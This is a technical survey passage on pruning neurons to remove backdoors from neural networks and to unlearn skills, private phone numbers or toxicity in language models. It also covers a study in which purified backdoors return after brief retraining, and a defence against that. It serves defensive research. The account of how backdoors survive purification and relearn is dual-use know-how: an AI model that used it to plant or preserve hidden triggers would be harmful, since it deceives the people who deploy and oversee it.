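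The method measures each neuron's contribution by working backwards through the layers from the network's output for a clean image. At each step, it divides a neuron's score among the neurons that feed into that neuron, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed. For every image, the top quarter of neurons in each layer get grade 2, the next quarter grade 1, and the rest grade 0. A neuron's grade for a class depends on the grades it gets most often for images of that class, and its final grade is its highest for any class.

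Unlike Fine-Pruning, using the highest grade protects neurons that only one class needs. This rule may also protect a backdoor neuron that contributes to the target class on clean images, and Xiao and colleagues accept that a few such neurons may remain.

Neurons with grade 2 typically make up about 30% of the network. Xiao and colleagues add randomly chosen neurons with grade 1 until they have 60% of the network, try several selections, and keep the one that gives the best accuracy. They then switch off the other neurons and train the network on clean data.

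This alone would reduce accuracy too much, so a second stage of training follows. It trains two versions of the network with shared weights, a complete one and a sparse one containing only the selected weights. Each learns from the clean images and from the other's predictions, while the algorithm repeatedly updates the selection to keep the largest weights. The sparse version is the final network.

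With 10% of the training data, CL-Guard reduced the average ASR for 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2.6%, and average accuracy stayed at 92.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the average ASR for nine attacks to 2.1%, but accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. Each of the five other defences left an average ASR of at least 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

These figures are weaker evidence about the choice of neurons than the earlier results, because CL-Guard retrains the weights extensively on clean data. However, Xiao and colleagues found that the defence worked less well when they chose the neurons at random, so the choice has some effect.

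Xiao and colleagues' comparison with ANP is doubtful. They report that ANP left an average ASR of 81.5% on CIFAR-10, and that against BadNets it left an ASR of 86.2% and an accuracy of only 58.4%. Dunnett and colleagues used the same benchmark software, the same network and fewer clean images, but found that ANP left an ASR below 0.1% and an accuracy of 85.0% against BadNets. Xiao and colleagues list 50 iterations for their experiments. If this also applied to ANP, its masks may have had far too little training, since the usual number is 2,000.

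### The criteria side by side

All these criteria depend on backdoor neurons differing measurably from the others, and some attacks are designed to prevent this. Against two such attacks, Li and colleagues found that ANP left attack success rates of 24.8% and 54.0%, while their own method left 13.2% and 18.1%.

The table compares the signs that the methods use and what each requires of the defender. Fine-Pruning and ANP are included for reference.

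| Method | Sign of a backdoor neuron | Data needed | Unit pruned | Fine-tuning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Low average activity on clean images | Clean images | Channels in the last convolutional layer | Yes |
| ANP | Small changes to the neuron cause errors on clean images | Clean images, 500 in the main tests | Neurons in all layers | No |
| Adversarial Weight Masking | The weight helps an added pattern to cause errors | Clean images, at least one per class | Single weights, mostly weakened | No |
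| Channel Lipschitzness | Unusually high limit on the reaction to input changes | None | Channels | No |
| Pre-activation entropy | Low entropy over the training set | The poisoned training set | Neurons | No |
| Batch normalisation statistics | Stored statistics differ from those on clean images | Clean images | Neurons | No |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | The mask falls while the damaged network recovers | Clean images, 500 in the main tests | Channels | Not normally |
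| Gradient pruning | Large effect on the error for triggered images | Clean images and triggered copies | Channels | Yes |
| CL-Guard | Low contribution to correct answers on clean images | Clean images, 10% of the training set | Neurons, then single weights | Yes, with two networks |

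## Pruning neurons to unlearn knowledge and skills in language models, 2023–2025

Backdoor defenders have no examples of the behaviour they want to remove, so they rely on indirect signs. But a developer who wants a language model to lose its ability to write code can easily collect examples of code. The developer can pass this code (the forget set) and other text (the retain set) through the model and look for neurons that respond mostly to code.

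Pruning also takes little compute. Most unlearning methods train the model further, and Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, cite an estimate that this takes 2% to 9% as much compute as training the model from scratch. To choose which neurons to prune, a developer only has to run the model on some text and perhaps calculate gradients.

Earlier research gave some reason to expect that pruning neurons could remove knowledge and skills from language models. Several studies had described a language model's feed-forward (MLP) layers as a memory, in which each neuron responds to certain patterns of text and makes certain next words more likely. Another had found that in BERT, an early language model, more than 80% of inputs activate less than 10% of the feed-forward neurons.

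### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots wanted a way to remove dangerous skills. They tested it on coding, which is a powerful skill but safe to experiment with. They observed that most neurons output a value near zero for most tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If a neuron's output is often far from zero on some set of text, the neuron probably matters for that text. They measured this importance in four ways, where z(d) is the neuron's output for token d, and |D| is the number of tokens in the set D:

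- I_freq = the share of tokens with z(d) > 0
- I_abs = (1 / |D|) · Σ |z(d)|
- I_rms = √((1 / |D|) · Σ z(d)²)
- I_std = √((1 / |D|) · Σ (z(d) − z̄)²), where z̄ is the neuron's mean output on D

The neuron's score compares its importance on the two sets:

score = I(forget set) / (I(retain set) + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Most experiments used I_abs, the average size of the output, because it gave the most reliable results.

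A neuron with an average output of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores 3. If a neuron averages 2 on both, it scores only 1, so the method keeps it even though it is much more active on code than the first neuron. A nearly silent neuron with averages of 0.01 and 0.001 scores about 10, so the method prunes it first, although this changes very little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, which retrains weights instead of pruning them. They also calculate a forget-to-retain ratio, but among the features with a high ratio they select those most active on the forget set.

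In each step of selective pruning, Pochinkov and Schoots calculated the scores from 100,000 next-token predictions and pruned the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores. They repeated this for 50 steps, until no feed-forward neurons were left. They recalculated the scores on the pruned model each time because other neurons may take over the function of the pruned ones. Without recalculation, accuracy on code sometimes rose again late in the process.

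Unlike ANP, which keeps the bias, they set a pruned neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias to zero, so it contributes nothing to later layers.

### What it cost to remove a skill

The experiments covered models from the OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa families, the largest with almost seven billion weights. For one pair of skills, the forget set was code in many programming languages and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of its code removed. For another, the forget set was Python and the retain set was code in general. Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to make image classifiers unable to recognise birds but still able to recognise other things.

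In the largest OPT model, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on other text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on other text had fallen by 20%. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well. A model that always gave equal probability to ten possible tokens would have a perplexity of 10. When the OPT model's perplexity on code had risen to 64 times its original value, its perplexity on other text had doubled.

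Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, while pictures of birds were easy to separate from other pictures. This is what we would expect if similar skills share neurons.

The same method could make a model less toxic, with offensive comments as the forget set and civil ones as the retain set. Pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic comments, out of 1,000 generated, from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 18.0 to 18.5.

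LLaMA 2, with seven billion weights, was much more fragile. Pochinkov and Schoots first pruned 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons. The share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second pruning step of the same size, the MMLU score was 0% and perplexity had risen from about 8 to more than 100,000. Measuring toxicity alone would not have revealed this damage, because the model still produced no comments above the toxicity threshold.

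This collapse occurred only when they pruned feed-forward neurons. They suspect they removed a few critical neurons with very large outputs, which the model's normalisation layers may depend on. Pruning can also damage behaviour that developers want to keep, such as refusing harmful requests.

Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to be more likely to remove a behaviour than other methods, which may only hide it. They did not test this by retraining the pruned models, because that would have taken a lot of compute. Later experiments showed that pruned concepts can return.

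### Why feed-forward neurons separated the skills better

An attention head also outputs a list of numbers, and Pochinkov and Schoots call each entry an attention neuron. They pruned attention neurons and feed-forward neurons separately and compared how well each separated code from other text. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on other text during the 50 steps.

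| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Pruning feed-forward neurons worked better than pruning attention neurons in every model family except Pythia, where the two were almost equal. Pruning whole attention heads worked worse than either. In a related test with 20 steps, it produced gaps of 15 to 19 points, compared with 35 to 38 for attention neurons.

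Pochinkov and Schoots think the reason is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa were trained with dropout, but Pythia was not. The two researchers had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, because a network trained this way needs spare copies of whatever it has learned. After seeing the results, they suggested that dropout makes feed-forward neurons specialise in particular tasks, and that it might do the same for attention neurons if applied to them.

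The evidence for this is weak. The four families also differ in their training data and design, so any of these differences could be responsible. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without dropout.

Another possible reason is that the scores suit feed-forward neurons better. They assume that a neuron conveys no information when its output is zero. This fits feed-forward neurons, whose activation function turns most negative sums into zero or nearly zero. Attention neurons have no such function. Most of them also output values near zero much of the time, but the outputs of some have two separate peaks or a wide spread, so distance from zero is a poorer guide to their importance. This would not explain the Pythia results, though, because Pythia's attention neurons have no activation function either.

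The advantage also depends on the task. When Pochinkov and Schoots instead tried to keep code and remove general text, the ranking of the importance measures changed, and some ways of pruning attention did worse than choosing neurons at random.

### Neurons that store a phone number

Developers may also want to remove something much narrower than coding skill, such as a single phone number. In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on publicly released emails from the energy company Enron, then looked for the neurons that helped it reproduce private details from them.

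To score a neuron, they raise its output in 20 steps from 0 to its normal value, β, and record how strongly each small change affects P, the probability of the private text given the words around it:

score = (β / 20) · Σ ∂P/∂w, at w = β/20, 2β/20, …, β

Here w is the neuron's output, and ∂P/∂w is the rate at which P changes with it. The sum is roughly how much P rises as the neuron goes from 0 to its normal output, so it estimates how much less likely the private text would be if this neuron alone were set to zero. A name or number usually consists of several tokens, so Wu and colleagues add up the effects on all of them. To remove several items at once, they find the highest-scoring neurons for each item, then set to zero the outputs of the neurons that appear for the most items.

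Unlike the selective pruning score, this score does not use a retain set, so a neuron that contributes to the private text can score high even if the model also needs it for everything else.

For phone numbers, they measured the danger of a leak by exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible phone numbers) − log₂(rank of the true number)

The rank is the true number's position when the model orders all possible numbers from most to least likely. If exposure falls by 1, someone who guesses in the model's order needs twice as many guesses. The table shows the results for 20 phone numbers. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts other Enron emails.

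| Model | Perplexity | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without training on the emails | 25.2 | 1.6 |
| BERT trained on the emails | 3.07 | 15.7 |
| The same, 200 neurons pruned by DEPN | 3.11 | 9.8 |
| The same, 200 random neurons pruned | 3.07 | 12.5 |
| BERT trained with noise that protects privacy | 5.43 | 3.1 |

DEPN reduced exposure by about 6, which means that guessing a number would take roughly 60 times as many attempts. Perplexity hardly changed. But the numbers in the emails remained far more exposed than in a model that had never seen the emails. Pruning random neurons achieved about half the reduction, so much of the effect seems to come from the memories being fragile enough to be disrupted by damage anywhere, and the rest from finding the right neurons.

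Wu and colleagues also tested whether the result depended on the wording of the prompt. In the emails, the phone numbers followed the words "Contact me at". With these words as the prompt, pruning reduced exposure from 12.5 to 9.8. Exposure fell only from 13.4 to 13.0 with "My phone number is", and from 13.0 to 12.8 with "You can call me at". They conclude that the method is robust because exposure fell for every prompt, but it fell so little for these last two that pruning seems mainly to have weakened the link between "Contact me at" and the numbers.

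The method also worked poorly on larger amounts of data. Pruning 2,000 neurons to remove 1,000 private items raised perplexity from 3.07 to 3.81 but reduced exposure only from 8.3 to 8.0. The method worked better on larger models, reducing exposure by 58% in BERT-large compared with 38% in BERT-base.

Their results for names are hard to interpret. They report that the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by each token's rank, fell from 1.21 to 1.15, but by their own formula it cannot be greater than 1.

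### Shifting a neuron's activity instead of deleting it

If a model uses a neuron for several skills, deleting it damages all of them. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) found that neurons in a small Gemma model that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers. They therefore developed Neuron Adjust, which keeps the neurons and changes their values only when the model seems to be using them for the unwanted skill.

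Before the model goes into use, the method records each neuron's sums before the activation function on the forget set and on the retain set. It describes each set of values by a normal distribution, with means μ_f and μ_r and standard deviations σ_f and σ_r. When the model later processes a request, the method compares how likely the neuron's current value v is under each distribution. If v fits the retain distribution at least as well, nothing changes. Otherwise, the method may replace it with

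v′ = μ_r − σ_r · (v − μ_f) / σ_f

The probability of replacing v is p_f / (p_f + p_r), where p_f and p_r are the likelihoods of v under the forget and retain distributions. The new value is as many standard deviations from the retain mean as v was from the forget mean, but on the opposite side. For example, a value one standard deviation above the forget mean becomes a value one standard deviation below the retain mean.

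For example, let the forget mean be 2, the retain mean 0, and both standard deviations 1. A value of 1.5 has a likelihood of about 0.35 under the forget distribution and 0.13 under the retain distribution. The method has a 73% chance of replacing this value with 0.5.

Li and colleagues tested this on Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion weights, using simple maths problems and Python exercises as the two skills. They adjusted between 0.5% and 3% of the neurons, choosing those with the largest difference between the two means. Adjusting more neurons removed more of the unwanted skill and had little effect on MMLU. Removing maths also made coding slightly worse. In their own comparison of methods, Li and colleagues say that Neuron Adjust only partly preserves a model's overall abilities. Their results may slightly overstate how well it works, because they ran each experiment three times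 and reported the best run.

Li and colleagues could use selective pruning to remove maths and keep coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep maths, the models produced nonsense after losing only one neuron in 10,000. The researchers think the two skills share neurons, but that alone would more naturally explain a loss of maths than a complete breakdown after so little pruning. Selective pruning may have removed critical neurons, as it apparently did in LLaMA 2.

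Neuron Adjust could make Llama-3-8B lose English, Spanish or Hindi without much effect on the other languages tested, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused a large loss in at least one other language.

Li and colleagues had more success with a second method, Key Space Detection, which treats the neurons in a layer as a group. It defines a box around their average activity on the forget set. If their activity falls inside the box during a request, the method stops the model and returns the message "Your query is not valid." For most tasks, the method reduced performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%.

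Neither Key Space Detection nor Neuron Adjust changes the model's weights. Key Space Detection is a filter that blocks requests, and Neuron Adjust intervenes while the model is running. The skill therefore remains in the model, and anyone who has the weights can get it back by running the model without the filter or the intervention.

### Knowledge that spans pictures and text

Some language models also accept pictures and may be able to answer a question about someone from either a photograph or a name alone. Unlearning often removes only one of these abilities. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that several existing methods made models lose facts when the question came with a picture, but the models could still answer more questions from text alone than with a picture.

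Their method, MANU, compares each neuron's activity on the two kinds of question. One of its four measures is

I_abs = |Z_multi − Z_text| / (Z_multi + Z_text + ε)

where Z_multi is the neuron's average absolute output on questions with a picture and Z_text is the average on questions without one. Two others make the same kind of comparison for how often the neuron is active and for its squared output. The fourth measures how widely its output varies within each kind of question. MANU adds up the four measures for the forget set, divides the total by the corresponding total for the retain set, and prunes the neurons with the highest ratios.

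This is an odd choice for knowledge that the two routes share. A neuron that responds equally strongly to a person's face and name scores 0 on I_abs, and the other two comparisons would also score it at or near 0. Only the fourth measure could identify this neuron, although it may be the one a developer wants to remove.

Liu and colleagues tested MANU on profiles of invented people, using a tenth of them as the forget set. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over questions with and without pictures.

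| Model | Neurons pruned | Forget set | Retain set | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 49.2 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| | 2% | 38.4 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| | 5% | 37.8 | 41.6 | 45.0 |
| | 10% | 34.8 | 34.2 | 43.1 |
| Idefics2-8B | None | 54.5 | 47.5 | 52.8 |
| | 2% | 36.5 | 44.0 | 50.8 |
| | 5% | 35.1 | 39.6 | 49.1 |
| | 10% | 30.2 | 35.8 | 48.9 |

Pruning the highest-ranked 2% of neurons was fairly selective, as LLaVA lost almost 11 percentage points on the forget set and 2 on the retain set. When pruning increased from 2% to 10%, it lost less than 4 more points on the forget set but more than 10 more on the retain set, so the neurons further down the ranking mostly served other knowledge. Liu and colleagues call their work a preliminary study and did not test whether the deleted facts could be recovered.

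In *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring neurons one at a time ignores how information flows from layer to layer. Their method, MIP-Editor, builds a path of neurons one layer at a time, starting at the first layer and adding the neuron that gives the path the highest joint score. For text, the joint score extends the idea behind DEPN by raising the outputs of all neurons on the path together, from 0 to their normal values. For images, it uses squared gradients.

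MIP-Editor sets the outputs of the selected neurons to zero and then retrains only those neurons. For a forget example x, the retraining minimises

‖h(x) − λ · ‖h₀(x)‖ · u‖²

where h(x) is the list of outputs at one layer of the edited model, h₀(x) is the same list in the original model, u is a random direction and λ is a scaling factor. This pushes the model's internal representation of x towards something meaningless. For retain examples, a similar term keeps h(x) close to h₀(x), and further training on the correct answers repairs lost knowledge.

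Li and colleagues compared this with MANU, using 5% of the examples as the forget set. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on the forget set, then on the retain set. The first four rows use the invented profiles, and the last two use CLEAR, another benchmark for models that accept pictures.

| Model and questions | Before | MANU | MIP-Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, profiles, with picture | 39.2 / 37.7 | 36.0 / 34.5 | 4.8 / 58.2 |
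| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, profiles, text only | 49.6 / 47.2 | 30.8 / 34.7 | 9.6 / 36.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, profiles, with picture | 56.8 / 51.6 | 56.0 / 52.1 | 38.4 / 47.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, profiles, text only | 50.4 / 52.6 | 48.8 / 52.2 | 36.8 / 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, CLEAR, with picture | 72.3 / 73.4 | 78.7 / 78.0 | 3.2 / 24.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEAR, with picture | 44.7 / 43.5 | 43.6 / 42.3 | 6.4 / 52.7 |

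In these tests, MANU removed almost nothing from LLaVA, although Liu and colleagues had reported a loss of about 10 points on the forget set for the same model, benchmark and share of profiles. On Qwen, it affected text questions much more than questions with pictures, the kind of imbalance it was meant to prevent.

MIP-Editor removed far more, but its effects on the retain set were erratic. Qwen's accuracy on questions with pictures rose by 20 points for the profiles and fell by 49 for CLEAR. The rise probably comes from the additional training on retain examples, so it doesn't show that the method left existing knowledge intact. The accuracy of 4.8% on the forget set is also suspiciously low. If these are the benchmark's multiple-choice questions and have no more than 20 options each, a model that had never seen the profiles would score higher by guessing. The edited model may be giving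 garbled answers or avoiding the correct one.

Pruning alone caused little forgetting. When Li and colleagues left out the retraining towards random directions, Qwen's accuracy on forget questions with pictures was 43.6%, slightly higher than before the edit. On text questions it fell only from 49.6% to 42.8%. Retraining the whole model towards random directions without pruning reduced accuracy on forget questions with pictures to 8.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on the corresponding retain questions to 14.7%. The retraining therefore caused most of the forgetting, and the path of neurons mainly limited the damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep.

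### Why ANP's criterion does not carry over unchanged

ANP prunes a neuron if small changes to it cause errors on clean data and the network doesn't need it to perform well on that data. To remove a skill such as coding this way, a developer would have to decide what counts as clean data. If it includes code, weakening a coding neuron with a mask raises the clean loss, so ANP would preserve the skill it is supposed to remove.

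If the clean data is the retain set, ANP searches for the changes to neurons that cause the most errors on ordinary text. A backdoor neuron in a classifier stands out because activating it pushes any picture towards the target label. But there is no reason to expect strengthening a coding neuron by 40% to disrupt the prediction of a news article efficiently. The most harmful changes are more likely to involve neurons that all text depends on, like those that apparently ruined LLaMA 2. ANP would keep these neurons because pruning them raises the clean loss. It might then prune nothing, or only sensitive neurons unrelated to coding.

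Coding neurons are also harder to remove with ANP if they are active on ordinary text. ANP can lower the mask of a dormant backdoor neuron to 0 without affecting the clean loss. If a neuron contributes to both code and prose, lowering its mask makes the model worse at prose, so the clean loss pushes the mask back towards 1.

None of these unlearning studies ran ANP, so their results can only show whether skills and ordinary text share neurons. Most of the evidence suggests that they do. In the largest OPT model, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by 35% also reduced accuracy on other text by 5%, whereas in Wu and Wang's main tests, ANP reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 1% and clean accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The comparison is rough, partly because the retain text still contained some code. But Python was also hard to separate from other code, as were several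 pairs of languages from each other.

Knowledge can be much more localised in an image classifier than in a language model. Pochinkov and Schoots used selective pruning to remove the class "rocket" from a 100-class classifier. Accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. The pruned neurons evidently contribute little to classifying other pictures. Strengthening them might also push other pictures towards the label "rocket", just as perturbing a backdoor neuron pushes pictures towards the target label. If so, ANP might find these neurons without any pictures of rockets.

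The phone numbers memorised by BERT are harder to classify. They resemble backdoors because a particular context produces a particular output, and pruning 200 neurons hardly affected the model's other predictions. But pruning 200 random neurons had half the effect, which suggests that the numbers were not stored in a few dedicated neurons. Backdoors also vary in how localised they are, and the hostile-tone backdoors that Hughes and colleagues planted in language models seemed to be as distributed as an ordinary skill. How well ANP's criterion suits a behaviour therefore depends less on whether an attacker planted it than on how localised it is and whether activating its neurons causes errors elsewhere.

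ANP's masks could still be useful for unlearning. A developer with a forget set could adjust them to minimise the usual sum of forget loss and retain loss. The developer could leave out the perturbation, which ANP needs only because its users don't have the trigger. The developer could also use the forget set to decide when to stop pruning, whereas ANP's users have to judge this from clean accuracy. However, testing on the forget set would measure forgetting only for the wording it contains. A developer who tested the pruned BERT with "Contact me at" would have seen a clear improvement, even though the same phone numbers remained almost as exposed after "You can call me at".

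## Backdoors that return after purification, 2024

Tests of pruning defences usually measured ASR immediately after purification (changing a trained model to remove a backdoor). In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a low ASR at that point means the backdoor is gone. They trained purified image classifiers a little further on data that included a few triggered images, and most of the backdoors came back.

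### The relearning test

On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues retrained each network for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images. A few of these images had the trigger and the target label: one for Blend, two for the clean-label attack, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. The remaining images were clean and kept the network accurate on ordinary inputs.

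The researchers planted backdoors in ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 networks by poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images. They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but their detailed results for ANP cover only CIFAR-10.

The table shows ASR before and after retraining, in percent, for ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The BTI-DBF defence reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the network with it. Exact purification fine-tunes the network with the real trigger instead.

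| Network | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Purified by ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| Purified by BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |

Retraining brought the average ASR of ANP-purified networks back to about 82% across the three architectures and the two higher poisoning rates. The average was lowest on DenseNet-161, at 71%, but that figure excludes BadNets, which ANP had failed to remove. Three defences based on fine-tuning with clean images did no better overall.

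Clean accuracy did not show that the backdoors had returned. For the ANP networks in the table, it averaged 93.7% before retraining and 94.1% afterwards, so someone who fine-tuned a purified network on data with a few poisoned images would see a slight improvement.

Blend at a poisoning rate of 1% was the one clear exception. After ANP, retraining raised its ASR only from 0.3% to 0.8%, less than the 2.8% that a clean network reached after the same retraining. The same backdoor returned to at least 95% with two of the fine-tuning defences and with BTI-DBF. ANP therefore seems to have removed this backdoor, although BadNets still returned to 87% at the same poisoning rate.

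### Why the test needs a clean network

Any network can learn a new backdoor from enough triggered images, so a purified network that reaches a high attack success rate (ASR) after retraining may have recovered the old backdoor or learned the trigger from scratch. Retraining a clean network on the same images for the same time shows how much a network can learn from scratch.

Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images small for this reason. With ten BadNets images instead of five, the clean network's ASR would have risen significantly, and the test would no longer have distinguished the two cases. Even the single Blend image raised the clean network's ASR to 8.1%, so new learning may account for a small part of the 54.9% after ANP. But new learning can't account for the 100% on BadNets, where the clean network stayed at 0.2%.

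The control does not rule out that purification makes any network easier to backdoor, whether or not it was previously backdoored. One could check this by applying ANP to a clean network and then retraining it, or by retraining a purified network on a trigger not used in its earlier training. The published tables include neither comparison.

### Exact purification

For exact purification, Min and colleagues added the real trigger to 10% of the defender's clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the network for 20 epochs. A real defender can't do this without the trigger, but the results show what is achievable. On ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, the average ASR rose only from 1.34% to 2.22% after retraining. Clean accuracy before retraining was 93.5%, one percentage point below that of the backdoored network.

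Before retraining, the two methods looked almost equally good. After retraining, the average ASR of BTI-DBF, which trains on reconstructed triggers, rose to 92% on the same networks. Wang and colleagues had already found that a reconstructed trigger can activate different neurons from the real one, and Min and colleagues likewise conclude that reconstruction doesn't recover all the features of the backdoor.

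Exact purification seems to add some resistance to the trigger as well as removing the backdoor, so a low ASR afterwards need not mean that the network has returned to its state before the attack. In three of the four settings with 5% or 10% poisoning, the purified network's average ASR after retraining was lower than that of the clean network. Exact purification trains the network to ignore the trigger on many correctly labelled examples, and a few contrary examples may not be enough to overcome that training.

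### Moving between the backdoored and the purified network

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation by mixing the weights of each purified network with those of the backdoored network it came from:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

Here W₀ contains all the weights of the backdoored network and W₁ those of the purified one. The mixture is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the purified network at t = 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its two values. For each t, they measured the error on triggered images, defined as 1 − ASR.

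For ANP and the other practical defences, ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, ASR was no higher than 2% at the halfway point, and the trigger stayed ineffective until the backdoored network made up more than 80%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed as the proportions varied.

They also interpolated between the weights of each purified network and those of the network from exact purification, and the trigger failed at every point along the line. They conclude that all the purified networks lie in the same region of possible weights, separate from the backdoored network. On this account, the practical defences stop too early, as soon as ASR is low, while the network is still close enough to the backdoored one for brief retraining to restore the backdoor.

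The curves are weaker evidence for this than they may appear. Because t is a fraction of each line's length, and the lines can differ in length, the same t can correspond to different distances. Retraining also may not follow a straight line.

ANP leaves the surviving neurons unchanged, so moving along the line from W₁ towards W₀ only restores the pruned neurons, with a mask of 1 − t. The backdoor neuron in the earlier example received a signal of 3 from the trigger, had a bias of −0.5 and fed the score for "plane" through a weight of 10. At t = 0.5 its output is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1, which adds 10 to the score, compared with 25 in the backdoored network. We would therefore expect ASR to rise along this line as the pruned neurons are restored, and the rise does not show that the other neurons still carry the backdoor.

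### Path-aware minimisation

If purified networks are too close to the backdoored one, a defence should push them further away. Min and colleagues designed path-aware minimisation (PAM) to do this. It starts from the backdoored network and trains on clean images together with images that contain a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. Each update has three steps:

1. Find the direction from the current weights W back to the backdoored weights: d = W₀ − W.
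2. Take a temporary step of length ρ in that direction: W̃ = W + ρ · d / ‖d‖.
3. Calculate the gradient of the error at W̃ and use it to update the current weights: W ← W − η · ∇L(W̃).

The number η is the learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning calculates the gradient at W, where the trigger may already have stopped working and the gradient gives little reason to change anything further. At W̃, which is closer to the backdoored network, the trigger works better and causes more error, so the update continues to remove the backdoor. (In the printed algorithm W starts equal to W₀, which makes d zero and the direction in step 2 undefined, so the first update needs separate treatment.)

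On ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24% before retraining and 4.55% afterwards. To see how much of this came from the temporary step, Min and colleagues varied its length for the Blend backdoor:

| ρ | Clean accuracy | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
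| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

This is better evidence for their explanation than the curves, because they changed the distance and the backdoor's return changed with it. Combining BTI-DBF with a general training method that looks for weights where small changes matter little did not have this effect, and ASR after retraining averaged 96.5%.

PAM reduced average clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7% on the ResNet-18 networks at 5% poisoning, about one point more than ANP did. The drop was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 points on Tiny ImageNet, where the average ASR also rose to 7.5% after retraining.

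For the main CIFAR-10 results, Min and colleagues used a ρ of 0.5 against two of the attacks and 0.9 against the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't match ρ to it. Min and colleagues suggest picking a ρ that keeps clean accuracy above a limit such as 92%. For Blend, the largest value in the table that meets this limit is 0.7, which would have worked well.

### Could the pruned neurons grow back?

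A backdoor that returns quickly suggests that part of it survived purification. In a pruned network, that part could have been in the neurons that ANP kept, or in pruned neurons that retraining switched back on.

Min and colleagues describe the retraining data and learning rates in their appendix but do not say whether they held the pruned neurons at zero. Training software updates every weight by default, so the neurons may have been free to change.

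Regrowth could be easy in networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-18. ANP prunes a neuron in these networks by setting its scale γ to zero, which doesn't erase the neuron's filter. A filter that detects the trigger therefore stays in the network, and retraining can reconnect it by changing only γ.

Whether training can move γ away from zero depends on the neuron's shift β. While γ is zero, the neuron's sum before ReLU is β for every image. If β is positive, ReLU passes changes in the sum on to the next layer, so γ has a gradient and can grow. If β is negative, like the −0.5 in the example, the output stays at zero after any slight change in the sum, so γ gets no gradient and the neuron stays off. However, in about half of the channels of a ResNet-18, the network adds the signal from an earlier layer before applying ReLU, so these channels can regrow even with a negative β if the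 total is positive.

If the pruned neurons did regrow, the 82% mainly measures how easily training can undo ANP. Deleting the pruned channels, as Wu and Wang had described for shrinking the network, would prevent this regrowth. Retraining would then have to build a new trigger detector from the remaining neurons. If the backdoor still returned much faster than a clean network could learn it, those neurons must have kept part of it.

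Without this comparison, the test shows that a network pruned by ANP in its usual form is unsafe to train further, but not that ANP chose the wrong neurons. Regrowth can't fully explain the study's results, though, because backdoors also returned after the fine-tuning defences, which switch no neurons off.

### Another team repeats the test, 2026

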